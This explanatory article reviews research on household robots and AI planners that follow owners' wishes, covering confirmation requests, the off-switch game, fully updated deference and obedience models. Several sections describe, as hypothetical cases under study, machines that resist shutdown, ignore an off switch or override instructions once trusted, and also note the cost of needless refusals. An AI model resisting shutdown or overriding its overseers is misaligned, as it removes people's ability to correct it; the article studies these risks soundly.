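# Robots that follow their owner's wishes and check before a risky action

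## What it means to follow an owner's wishes, and when a check is needed

A household robot does chores in a home, usually on spoken or typed instructions. Its owner is the person whose wishes it should serve. Owners leave out most of the detail when they talk to a robot, as they do with each other, and they sometimes ask for things they would regret. A robot that follows every instruction literally will therefore sometimes do damage, but one that asks about every instruction is hardly worth having. Building a robot that does what its owner wants, yet stops to ask, object or refuse when an instruction looks mistaken, unclear or dangerous, is a problem for both robotics and AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act on the goals people actually have for them.

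### The passport on the kitchen table

Suppose an owner who is leaving the house tells the robot, "Throw out everything on the kitchen table." The table has two pizza boxes, a bowl of fruit, a tub of last night's rice and a heap of old papers on it. There may be a passport among the papers that the owner has forgotten about.

The instruction is what the owner said. The intent is what the owner meant by it, which here is roughly "get rid of the rubbish and the old papers". The owner's preferences are how good each outcome would be for the owner, including outcomes that never crossed the owner's mind that morning, such as standing at an airport desk with no passport. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, separates the first two in a similar way: an AI system can do "what I instruct it to do" or "what I intend it to do". For most of what is on the table the distinction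 makes no difference. For some of it, it does:

| On the table | Instruction, taken literally | Intent | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza boxes | throw out | throw out | throw out |
| Bowl of fruit | throw out | keep | keep |
| Rice the owner plans to eat, but which has gone off | throw out | keep | throw out |
| Passport inside the heap of papers | throw out | throw out, with the heap | keep |

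The fruit bowl is the familiar case of a machine that takes words too literally, and a robot that understands fairly well how people talk will get it right. That understanding is hard to achieve. Gabriel notes that an AI system may need a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture and institutions that let people understand what a phrase implies. The rice case is unusual because the literal reading happens to serve the owner better than the intended one.

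The passport is the hard case because the owner has forgotten it is there. If the robot asked "Do you mean the papers too?", the owner would honestly answer yes, and the robot would throw out the passport with the rest. This would happen even if, as one could object, the owner never intended anything about the passport. Gabriel writes that intentions may be faulty even when a person expresses them clearly.

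Preferences might seem the right target, but a robot can observe only its owner's behaviour. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), a review of the research, lists "revealed preferences" as one possible goal, where the system does what a person's behaviour shows they prefer. If an owner puts unopened post in the bin every week, a robot that learned from this habit could throw away an envelope containing a renewed passport. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns more generally that preferences inferred from choices may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (people limit what they want to what they think they can get). Asking the owner gives better but still imperfect evidence, because preferences are not necessarily stable or easy to elicit, as *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out. An owner who agrees to throw out old concert tickets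 on Monday may want them back by Friday.

The passport might also belong to a lodger with whom the owner has quarrelled. The owner's instruction, intent and preferences may then all favour putting it in the bin, but the robot still should not do so. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) points out that any of these three can be misinformed, irrational or unethical. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* concludes that there must be limits on what users can have AI systems do to other people.

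### Four responses and three errors

The robot at the table can respond in four ways. It can act on its best reading of the instruction and throw things out. It can ask a clarifying question about what the instruction means, such as "Do you want the fruit gone as well?" It can make a confirmation request before a specific action, such as "There is a passport in this pile. Shall I throw it out?" Or it can refuse, with or without giving a reason.

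The passport example shows why a clarifying question differs from a confirmation request, though people tend to confuse them. A clarifying question can only establish what the owner intends, and here the intent was the problem. The confirmation request works because it reminds the owner of a forgotten fact. A robot may therefore need to check an instruction even when its meaning is plain. A vague confirmation request ("Shall I proceed?") is worth very little, since it contains nothing that could change the owner's mind.

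A design can go wrong in three ways. The robot may do something harmful, ask a question whose answer was obvious or didn't matter, or refuse to do something it should have done. Reducing one of these errors usually increases another. Suppose one heap of papers in 500 hides something the owner would badly miss, such as a passport. A robot that never asks will destroy something important once in every 500 heaps, while one that asks about every heap will prevent that loss but ask 499 unnecessary questions. Which robot is better depends on how bad losing a passport is compared with being interrupted. Some designs record how bad each outcome is in a table and choose the response with the lowest expected loss.

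Needless questions are harmful as well as irritating, because people who have to approve many actions start to approve them without looking, which is known as approval fatigue. By the 300th heap, the owner may be saying yes without hearing the whole question. Refusal can also do harm that is easy to miss. An owner who cannot clear the table without help is worse off each time the robot declines for no good reason, even though refusing is often the safe choice for a robot holding a knife.

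Some of the trade-off is avoidable. The robot could look through the papers before asking the owner anything. If it finds a passport, it can ask a specific question, and if it finds only pizza menus, it can continue. It could also throw out the boxes now and leave the papers until the owner comes home. Both approaches require the robot to tell which part of the task is risky, but not to have a better theory of what the owner wants.

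### What makes an action risky

A robot deciding when to check should first consider whether anyone can undo the action. If it puts a passport in the kitchen bin, the owner can take it out that evening. Once the rubbish has been collected, or if throwing the passport out means shredding it, the owner can't get it back. The risk therefore arises at a particular step, and checking just before that step protects the owner about as well as checking at the start, with fewer interruptions.

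How much a single action or instruction affects also matters. An owner who says "everything" is making a decision about dozens of objects, most of which they did not picture while speaking. An action can also have effects outside the room. A robotics lab writing in The Conversation, where academics write for the general public, gives the example of a preschooler who tells a daycare robot to throw a ball out of the window. The ball might land in the yard, or in a busy street where it could make a driver swerve. The same throw towards a child playing catch is harmless, so a fixed list of forbidden movements would not help much.

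An owner's confirmation is not enough when the action could injure someone else. If a distracted owner tells a robot to run the garbage disposal with spoons stuck inside, the robot can ask and then go ahead, because the owner can accept the loss of the spoons. In another of the lab's examples, a kitchen robot is told to lift a knife and walk forward while a human chef is standing in front of it. Nobody can accept a stab wound on the chef's behalf, so the owner's confirmation would not justify going ahead. If the robot cannot avoid the chef, it has to stop or leave the knife alone.

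Checks also have to be selective because a robot makes so many movements. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time, at 10,000 movements a day, makes 100 mistakes a day. No owner will answer 10,000 questions a day to catch them. Most of those mistakes will be minor, such as a dropped sock or a badly placed cup, so the designer has to make the robot ask only when a mistake could do harm that an apology won't fix.

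### How a language-model planner runs a robot

Many of the robots in research on these problems take their instructions through a language-model planner. A language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Engineers give the planner the owner's instruction, a description of the scene (often from a second program that labels what the cameras see) and a list of the robot's skills, which are self-contained routines for movements such as going to a place or picking up or putting down an object. The planner then writes the next step in words, such as "pick up the pizza box", or in a few lines of code. Ordinary software matches that step to a skill, and the skill computes the motor commands. When the skill finishes or fails, the software adds the result to the text, and the planner writes another step. General-purpose models already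 do part of this work in commercial machines. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of what robots can do, Rivière and Denain (2026) report that the robot maker Figure has connected its humanoids to OpenAI's models. They expect such models to do more of the work of understanding a task, deciding where objects belong and tracking progress through a plan.

In this arrangement, the next action exists as a line of text before the robot moves, so a designer can add a check at that point. The arrangement also has an equally important weakness, because the planner works only from the description it receives. If that description includes a "stack of papers" but not the passport inside it, the planner has to rely on the general fact, common enough in its training text, that people leave important documents in stacks of papers to come up with a useful question. Vision-language-action models, a different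 family of systems, go more or less directly from camera images and words to movement, often with no written step that anyone could inspect.

### Home robots in late 2026

Households can now buy or hire a humanoid robot, but people still supply much of the judgement. The robotics company 1X sells its Neo for around $20,000 (Maule, *Would you trust a humanoid robot with your household chores?*). For tricky tasks, an employee wearing a virtual reality headset takes over remotely (Sandoval, *Humanoid home robots are on the market*, 2026). In San Francisco, Tau Robotics charges $60 for a weekly cleaning by two robots. Human pilots operate them remotely, although a cofounder says the machines can vacuum and mop unaided (Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco*, 2026).

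Even the physical part of the kitchen-table instruction is harder than it sounds. Rivière and Denain found in February 2026 that tidying and laundry folding were the household tasks closest to real use, but no robot had yet shown that it could take a full bag out of an indoor bin or tie it shut. So for now, a pilot several miles away or the owner may well be the one who notices the passport. In MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026), a reporter who booked Tau's robots says she put her mail away before they arrived, though her concern was the cameras.

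### What software agents can show about robots

Few robots act alone in homes, so some of the best evidence on checking comes from software agents. These are programs in which a language model carries out tasks on a computer, such as editing files, running commands or sorting email. Much as in a robot with a planner, the model writes an action as text and other software executes it. An instruction to "delete everything in this folder", when the folder contains a tax return, raises the same problem as the kitchen table example, with the same four possible responses and the same three possible errors. Users of these products routinely receive confirmation requests and have answered far more of them than participants in any robot experiment, so researchers can measure how people respond to the requests as well as what the agent does.

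The comparison between software agents and robots is weak in a few places. If a software agent stops before a deletion, the files stay as they are until the user replies. A robot carrying a pan of hot oil cannot simply freeze while it waits for an answer, a walking robot that halts in mid-step may fall over, and some physical acts leave no time for a question at all. Physical mistakes are also harder to undo. Deleted files often survive in a backup, although a sent email does not come back, but there is no backup of a shredded passport or a scalded hand. An agent can also read the exact name of every file it is about to delete, while a robot has to find out what is in a heap of papers. Results from software therefore apply best when a robot has a plan and time to ask, as when it could leave the papers on the table until evening. They apply much less well when it has to react immediately,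 as when the pan begins to slip.

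## The off-switch game: why an uncertain robot waits for its owner

A designer can write a rule that makes a robot check with its owner. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether a robot could have a reason to check without such a rule. They started from a worry about machines with a fixed goal. As Stuart Russell, a co-author, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Such a machine can't reach its goal once it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even without a survival instinct.

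The off-switch game changes the robot's goal to doing whatever is best for its owner, but leaves the robot unsure what that is. If the owner reaches for the switch, the robot therefore has evidence that its plan is bad. The model is a game in the mathematical sense, with two players whose choices together determine the outcome. It is theoretical work rather than an experiment, and it is useful mainly because it shows which conditions a robot's willingness to wait depends on.

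### Three choices and what each is worth

The robot is considering one action, such as throwing out the heap of papers on the kitchen table. Let U stand for how good that action would be for the owner, with negative numbers for harm. The owner knows U. The robot doesn't, though it can put probabilities on the possible values. It moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once, without giving the owner a chance to stop it. The result is worth U.
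- It can switch itself off. The result is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. If the owner lets it go ahead, the result is worth U. If the owner switches it off, the result is worth 0.

The off switch stands for any veto that works, so an owner who says "no" to a confirmation request is in effect pressing it.

The robot compares these choices by expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by probability. Acting is worth E[U], the expected value of U, and stopping is worth 0. The value of waiting depends on how the owner decides. Suppose the owner is rational, meaning they allow the action when U is zero or more and stop it otherwise. The robot then always gets the larger of U and 0, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

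The larger of U and 0 is always at least U and at least 0. The same holds for the averages, so waiting is never worse than acting or stopping. If the robot thinks that both benefit and harm are possible, waiting is strictly better than either, because the owner will block a harmful action and allow a good one. Even a robot that is 99.9% sure of its plan has a reason to wait, though a smaller one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem in decision theory that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

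The proof assumes that asking the owner doesn't reduce the payoff and that the owner's decision follows U. The argument fails without the second assumption. If the owner pressed the switch at random, waiting would yield a weighted average of U and 0, which can't exceed the larger of the two.

### The kitchen table in numbers

Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the heap is all rubbish and a 40% chance that it hides something the owner needs. Clearing it is worth +10 in the first case and -20 in the second. Acting without waiting for the owner is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 20 = -2, and stopping is worth 0. An owner who never errs would let the robot clear the heap only if it is all rubbish, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

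Now suppose the owner gives the wrong answer one time in ten. Good clearances go ahead nine times in ten, which contributes 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 = 5.4. One bad clearance in ten also slips through, at a cost of 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.8. Waiting is now worth 4.6, which is still much better than acting or stopping. But if the robot is 95% sure that the heap is rubbish, the same owner becomes a slight hindrance, because the good clearances lost to mistaken vetoes outweigh the bad ones that correct vetoes prevent:

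| Chance that the heap is rubbish | Act | Stop | Wait, owner never errs | Wait, owner errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | -17 | 0 | 1 | -0.9 |
| 60% | -2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.45 |

With this fallible owner, the robot does best to wait when its confidence lies between about 18% and just under 95%, and to decide for itself outside that range. Whether it should wait therefore depends on its doubt and the owner's reliability, as well as on the stakes. If the hidden item were worth 200 to the owner instead of 20, then at 95% confidence acting would be worth -0.5 and waiting 7.55. With the item worth 20, asking even an owner who never errs adds only 1 point at 95% confidence, so the robot shouldn't ask if the question would annoy the owner by more than that.

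Most people take more care when more is at stake, so it is crude to assume that the owner errs at a flat rate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use a noisily rational owner, who usually but not always picks the option they prefer and errs less when that option is much better. In their formula, the owner lets the action go ahead with probability 1 / (1 + e^(-U/β)). The number β measures the owner's unreliability, from perfectly rational near zero to little better than a coin toss when β is very large.

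This modest change in the assumed pattern of the owner's mistakes reverses the robot's decision in the last row of the table. The owner still wrongly vetoes a +10 clearance one time in ten but, by the formula, wrongly approves a -20 clearance only about one time in 82. Waiting at 95% confidence is then worth 8.54, slightly more than the 8.5 from acting.

For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the advantage of waiting over the next best choice:

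Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] - |μ| × Pr(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the owner allows the action, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises as the action gets better. The first term grows with the robot's doubt and with the owner's ability to tell good actions from bad ones. The second term is how strongly the robot already leans one way, multiplied by how often the owner would overrule it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not give the toddler an off switch, because it has little doubt about what to do and the toddler has almost no ability to judge.

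"The Off-Switch Game" calculates how adding doubt affects a robot that serves customers whose tastes it can observe only roughly. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Doubt beyond that point made it readier to wait but less useful, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from, as a household robot would.

### When the robot is wrong about its owner

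Even slightly unreliable answers from the owner can remove a robot's reason to wait. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows this with a software assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for its user, Alice. The assistant's estimate of the booking's value to her is spread evenly from -10 to 90. Booking outright is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answers are perfectly reliable. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, the assistant does better to book without asking. Her answers might mislead because she is lying or deceiving herself about what she likes, or because the assistant mishears her.

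Neth accepts that the assistant is right not to ask in such a case if its starting estimates are reasonable. But the off-switch game was appealing because designers would not have to specify the owner's preferences correctly, since the owner could always step in. If the robot's willingness to be stopped depends on its starting estimates, the designers have to get those right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Neth also points out that deferring is different from listening. A robot that could hear the answer and still choose freely would never lose by listening, but it might hear "no" and throw out the papers anyway.

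Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a robot whose model of its owner is wrong from the start. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory behind the off-switch game, in which a robot learns a person's preferences while acting for them. In Carey's example, the robot has a one in ten chance of having a sign error that makes it count a harm as a benefit. In the kitchen example, such a robot would score a lost passport as +20. It would rate clearing the heap as good whether or not there was a passport inside, so it would have no doubt about what to do and would treat the owner's "no" as a mistake. In Carey's example, the error leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average. The owner can gain at most 2, so the robot isn't worth having, however the owner instructs it. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot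 ignores it.

Carey then tries several repairs. If the designer forces the robot to obey a shutdown instruction, the owner can again expect a gain (0.9 on average), but only as long as the robot cannot avoid situations in which the owner can give that instruction. A large reward for shutting down makes even a sound robot switch itself off. A reward exactly equal to what the robot expects to lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch would leave the robot slightly worse off, but fails if it would leave the robot slightly better off. Carey concludes that a robot needs a small, separate shutdown module that is simple enough for engineers to verify, can override everything else, and gives the robot no reason to remove it.

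The theorem still holds if the robot's model of its owner is sound. But a faulty model is one of the main reasons to want an off switch, so for household robots, Carey's case for a separate module seems right to me.

### A robot that has learned enough

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model is limited because the owner's veto is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, turns this into a general objection.

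The Arbital entry describes an AI system that is unsure which of three sets of preferences is correct and assumes that people know. It begins to act on the first set. When its programmers move towards the off switch, it infers that the first set is wrong and gives each of the other two a 50% probability. If no single plan suits both, the system may do best to shut down and let people act on the right set, even if they are less capable than it is. The entry then adds another option, in which the system avoids shutdown, gathers evidence until the right set is clear, and then acts on it. For a very capable system, this could easily produce a better result than leaving the job to people, so a system that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown now.

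Designers can't avoid this problem by making the preferences impossible to learn. The system had a reason to defer only because people's behaviour reflects what they want, which means the system can also learn what they want by watching them.

In the kitchen, the same process looks fairly harmless. After a year of answers, the robot may be 99% sure about a typical heap. If its owner errs one time in ten, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 8.89, so the robot stops asking, and most owners would be glad. Defenders of the approach argue that the process is harmless in general, because a robot that has really learned its owner's preferences does no harm by acting on them and would know if shutting down were better for the owner.

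The reply works only if the true preferences were among the possibilities the robot started with. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI system that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The system is unsure only about the colour, so it has a reason to ask about that but not about the paperclips. Fully updated deference is essentially the problem Carey raised, with the added point that more learning won't fix it.

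Even a well-informed robot would keep asking under some preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent which cares about respecting people's preferences is unlikely to be indifferent to whether it dodges their orders. An owner may likewise mind not being consulted. If acting without asking takes 1 point from the owner whatever the outcome, the expected value of acting at 99% confidence falls from 9.7 to 8.7, and waiting, at 8.89, is the better choice again.

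A household robot is also unlikely to become completely certain, because much of its uncertainty is about facts. It could know its owner's tastes perfectly and still not know what is in this morning's heap. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in a footnote that a robot that knew its owner's preferences exactly could still choose a disastrous action if it lacked some fact that the owner had.

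### When the robot has seen something the owner has not

The robot may also know something the owner doesn't. For example, it may have looked through the papers while the owner was upstairs. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study cases in which each side sees only part of the situation. They find that even a robot that shares its owner's interests exactly, and whose owner is perfectly rational, sometimes does best not to ask.

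In their main example, a user wants a software assistant to delete some files. The user's computer runs either an old or a new operating system, which only the user knows. The assistant has received a piece of code that works on only one of the two, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
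|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | -5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs the new system | -1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?", a user with the old system should refuse, since running the code would be worth -1 on average, and a user with the new system should agree, since it would be worth +2. The overall average is then 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, because the worst that unapproved code can do is fail harmlessly. A user who hears the question also learns that the code is for the new system.

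Garber and colleagues prove that telling people more, but not everything, can make an assistant check with them less often. In one variant of the game, they let the user see the operating system's full version number instead of only its first digit. The average result improved from 1 to 1.33, but under the best plan the assistant asked less often. They also construct games in which allowing the assistant one extra message changes it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

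If the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, always waiting is again among the best plans. In the file example, an assistant that named the type of code when it asked would let the user approve exactly the two matching combinations, for an average of 2. This is a mathematical reason to prefer a confirmation request that mentions the passport over a bare "Shall I proceed?"

### Later versions of the game

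The original game takes the robot's doubt as given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have the robot learn from choices that the owner reports, such as which of two risottos she prefers when they differ only in the amount of butter. The robot fits a statistical model of her taste, including how sure it can be about each recipe, and then decides whether to make a new recipe, stay with the old one or ask her. The owner may mix up two dishes that she likes about equally. An earlier reworking, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), represented an irrational owner as someone who picks the worse option, an approach that Benavoli and colleagues reject as counterintuitive.

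Their results fall into four cases:

| | Robot has no uncertainty | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Owner is rational | Asking is never worse | Asking is always best |
| Owner is fallible | Asking is never best | Asking is best if the doubt is large enough relative to the owner's errors |

If communicating with the owner carries a penalty, a robot without uncertainty never asks, even when the owner is rational. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the owner's taste, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty did defer, and which of three methods they used made little difference. However, the simulated robot and owner had the same starting assumptions, which the researchers concede is unlikely in real use.

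*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025), by the same researchers, looks at a different kind of fallibility, in which the owner has no ranking of two options. An owner asked whether a clear table matters more than a child's old drawings may be unable to say. If the robot insists on an answer, it may get one on Monday and the opposite on Friday. The owner then looks unreliable, and the robot has less reason to ask next time, even though the problem was the question. The paper proposes letting the owner answer that the options can't be compared, and building robots that can represent that answer.

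They also propose giving an instruction to shut down absolute priority, so that no amount of value from the task could outweigh it. This is the "non-Archimedean" part of the title, which means that one value counts as infinitely larger than another. In the original game, by contrast, the robot waited only if waiting had the higher expected value. Thornley, a philosopher, would leave the gaps in the robot's own preferences instead, so that it has no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this design would not require the robot to be uncertain about its goal.

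*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the game from a single decision to a long series of them, and gives the person a choice as well. At each step, the robot chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same moment the person chooses whether to trust it or check. A correction can happen only if the robot asks and the person checks. If the robot asks and the person trusts it, the action goes ahead unexamined.

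Both players receive the same score, with a large penalty for an unsafe action and small penalties for each question and each check. Overman and Bayati prove that whenever the robot gains by acting instead of asking, the person can't be worse off. This is true almost by definition when the score is shared, and it is harder to write a score that captures what the person cares about. They also show that, if safe behaviour is possible, some safe plan minimises the penalty from questions and checks, and neither side can lower that penalty by changing its own behaviour while staying safe.

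Researchers tested the idea on a simulated grid where a program had learned an efficient route before they put lava across it. The simulated person could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, and corrected the program by picking a safe move at random. Unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. At first, both sides asked or checked about half the time. By the end, they did so 28.2% of the time, mostly near the lava.

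A more realistic test used 144 office and household tasks with vague instructions, such as a request to give guests access to a smart lock that didn't say for how long. Two language models learned to coordinate their questions and checks at the risky steps, and safety violations fell. The researchers had marked those steps and their dangers in advance, but nobody will do that for an owner's kitchen. One of the two models played the person, so the test did not capture the boredom a real person would feel after hundreds of questions. Overman and Bayati leave tests with human overseers to future work.

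## When a robot should depart from an instruction: the obedience model

In the off-switch game, the robot proposes an action and the owner allows or stops it. At home, the owner usually proposes the action and the robot has to decide whether to do it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies that decision over a long series of instructions. It compares a robot that follows every instruction with one that treats instructions as evidence of what the owner prefers. The second robot does whatever looks best given all the owner's instructions so far, even if that differs from the latest one.

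### Measuring obedience

At each step, the owner names one of several possible actions. Every action has features, which are measurable properties the owner might care about, such as how much clutter it removes or how long it takes. The owner's preferences are a list of weights, one for each feature, and the value of an action a is the weighted sum:

R(a) = θ₁φ₁(a) + θ₂φ₂(a) + …

Here φ₁(a) is how much of the first feature the action has, and the weight θ₁ is how much the owner cares about it. The owner knows the weights, and the robot has to infer them. The weights never change, and what happens at one step does not affect the next. The owner is noisily rational and names action a with probability proportional to e^(R(a)/β), where β again measures unreliability.

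Obedience at step n is the probability that the robot does what the owner says:

Oₙ = P(robot's action = instructed action)

The autonomy advantage is how much better the robot's choice is, on average, than the instructed one:

Δₙ = E[R(robot's action) - R(instructed action)]

A robot that always obeys has an advantage Δ of zero, so a robot can improve on its instructions only by sometimes disobeying them. Disobeying doesn't guarantee an improvement, and Δ can be negative.

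### Five letters

Suppose the robot sorts official letters, and the owner says "keep" or "bin" about each one. The robot doesn't know whether this owner prefers to keep such letters, so it starts with even odds. The right choice is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. The stakes are the same for every letter, so a noisily rational owner gives the wrong instruction at a constant rate, say one time in five. An owner who prefers to keep the letters is then four times as likely to say "keep" as one who doesn't. Each "keep" therefore multiplies the odds that the owner prefers to keep them by four, and each "bin" divides those odds by four.

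| Day | Instruction | Odds that the owner prefers to keep letters | Robot's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | keep | 4 to 1 | keeps |
| Tuesday | keep | 16 to 1 | keeps |
| Wednesday | keep | 64 to 1 | keeps |
| Thursday | keep | 256 to 1 | keeps |
| Friday | bin | 64 to 1 | keeps |

On Friday, keeping the letter is worth about 9.8 on average and binning it about 0.2, so the robot disobeys. If the owner had said "bin" on Tuesday, after a single "keep", the odds would have been even and the robot would have had no reason to disobey. With more features, instructions about one kind of object also affect how the robot treats others. For example, if an owner always keeps official papers, the robot has a reason to take a passport out of the heap on the kitchen table, provided it can see the passport.

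The same arithmetic can lead the robot to misjudge what the owner wants. Suppose the owner switched to online statements on Thursday night and really does want the paper ones thrown away. The robot assumes that preferences never change, so the owner would have to say "bin" four times just to bring the odds back to even.

### What a fallible owner gains

Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot obeys every instruction if and only if its owner is perfectly rational. When the owner never errs, the robot can rule out any preferences under which one of the instructions so far would have been a mistake. The latest instruction is the best action under all preferences that remain, so it is also best on average, and the robot gains nothing by doing something else.

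If the owner sometimes errs, the best robot averages the possible weights by probability and picks the action that scores highest. On average this can't do worse than obeying, because the instructed action is always one of the options the robot compares. With more instructions, the robot's estimate approaches the owner's true weights, unless it ruled those out at the start. The robot can then recognise and correct the owner's errors, so it eventually does strictly better than a robot that always obeys.

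In the long run, such a robot follows only the instructions that are right. In the letters example, its obedience falls to 80% and its advantage rises to 2 points a letter. An owner who is right only 60% of the time can gain more, 4 points a letter, but has to wait longer. Four "keep" instructions from this owner bring the odds to only about 5 to 1, compared with 256 to 1 from the more reliable owner. Simulations by Milli and colleagues showed the same pattern.

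All of this assumes that the owner knows best what is good for them and that the owner and the robot have the same information. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig, 2026) models an assistant that may override a person because the two have different information. The model can lead to a "safety trap", in which the assistant avoids harm indefinitely but the person never reaches their goal.

### Which estimate stays closer to obedience

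Averaging over every possible set of weights takes a lot of computation, so Milli and colleagues also consider two shortcuts. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the most probable set of weights, given the robot's starting assumptions and the owner's instructions. The maximum likelihood estimate is the set of weights that makes those instructions most probable, without using the starting assumptions.

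Suppose the designers give the letter-sorting robot starting odds of 10 to 1 that people prefer to keep official letters, and the owner's first instruction is "bin". For a robot that uses the starting odds, the instruction lowers them to 2.5 to 1 in favour of keeping, so it disobeys. A maximum likelihood robot, which ignores those odds, bins the letter. Milli and colleagues prove that a maximum likelihood robot follows the first instruction whenever some possible preferences would make that instruction the best choice, which includes every case where any of the other robots would follow it. The proof assumes that the owner is noisily rational and that the size of the weights is capped.

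Maximum likelihood also works better when the robot misjudges its owner's reliability. If the robot wrongly assumes that the owner is right 60% of the time instead of 80%, it scales all its estimated weights by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. In the letter example, it follows the majority of past instructions whether it assumes 60% or 80%. By contrast, the robot with starting odds of 10 to 1 would obey from the second "bin" if it judged the owner's reliability correctly, but only from the sixth if it assumed 60%.

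So the theoretically best method is more fragile, and Milli and colleagues suggest that designers may prefer the approximation for that reason. But the guarantee covers only the first instruction. After two "keep" instructions, a maximum likelihood robot would already overrule a "bin" instruction.

### When the robot leaves out something the owner cares about

A robot can infer weights only for features it knows about. For example, a tea-making robot that measures only the tea's strength will infer that its owner wants tea either as strong or as weak as possible, because no weight on strength alone makes a medium cup the best choice. If the owner asks for medium, the robot can only conclude that the owner has made a mistake.

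Milli and colleagues simulated this problem with owners who cared about ten features and chose among ten actions. They varied the number of features a maximum likelihood robot knew about from one to twenty, and measured the results at the start, after 10 steps and after 100. The last row below comes from their proof about reliability, not from the simulations.

| Robot's mistake | Obedience | Autonomy advantage |
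|---|---|---|
| Leaves out features the owner cares about | lower than it should be | can be negative, so the owner would be better off with blind obedience |
| Adds irrelevant features | higher than with the right model | positive, and eventually reaches the maximum |
| Misjudges the owner's reliability | unchanged | unchanged |

Giving a robot too few features and giving it too many have opposite effects on its obedience, because each extra feature adds another possible explanation for an instruction. If there are ten actions, a robot with only one feature in its model will only choose the action with the most or the least of that feature, so it can't follow an instruction to take any of the other eight. A robot with twenty features can find weights that explain almost any instruction. Designers should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

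The main objection to the whole approach is that a robot with an incomplete model disobeys most when the owner has a reason that the model leaves out, which is when it most needs to listen. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this danger and warn that "the autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret".

### Starting obedient and earning latitude

Their reply is that the robot should begin by obeying and check its model before relying on it. For the first B instructions, it does as the owner says. Meanwhile it treats each instruction as if it were the first, estimates the owner's weights from that instruction alone, and works out whether it would have followed it. A maximum likelihood robot with the right features should follow almost every first instruction. The robot therefore calculates:

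Õ₁ = (number of instructions it would have followed) / B

If Õ₁ is clearly below 1, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise, it starts acting on its own estimate. In simulations with a trial period of ten instructions, this test improved the performance of robots that were missing features and made no difference to the performance of robots that had enough.

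In Carey's counterexample, a robot passes the test but then acts against its owner's wishes. Suppose the owner puts letters into a tray for keeping, next to an identical tray for shredding, and the robot's software records putting a letter in either one as "put in tray". The robot predicts every instruction perfectly throughout the trial. Once it is free to choose, it puts every letter in the shredding tray. If the software confused shutting down with another action in the same way, the robot could ignore shutdown instructions permanently.

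Benavoli and colleagues would give shutdown instructions absolute priority. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends that priority to a set of separate safety rewards, all ranked above the task, instead of relying for safety on inferred preferences.

A robot can sometimes detect that its software lacks a feature that matters to a person, but it can also miss the gap. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) asked 12 people to guide a robot arm holding a cup of coffee past a laptop. The software could consider distance to the table and the laptop, but not distance to a person. When people steered the cup away from their own bodies, no available explanation fitted well, and the software correctly reported low confidence in all of them. From another starting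 position, some people's routes happened to avoid the laptop as well, and the software assigned high confidence to the explanation that they were protecting it.

In a second study, 12 other people pushed the arm to correct it while it moved. One version of the software learned less from corrections it couldn't explain. When people corrected something outside its model, this version ended up closer to the behaviour they were trying to teach, and it did no worse on the other tasks. But it still had no way to learn the missing preference. This suggests that a household robot should obey an instruction it can't explain, but not draw any wider lesson from it.

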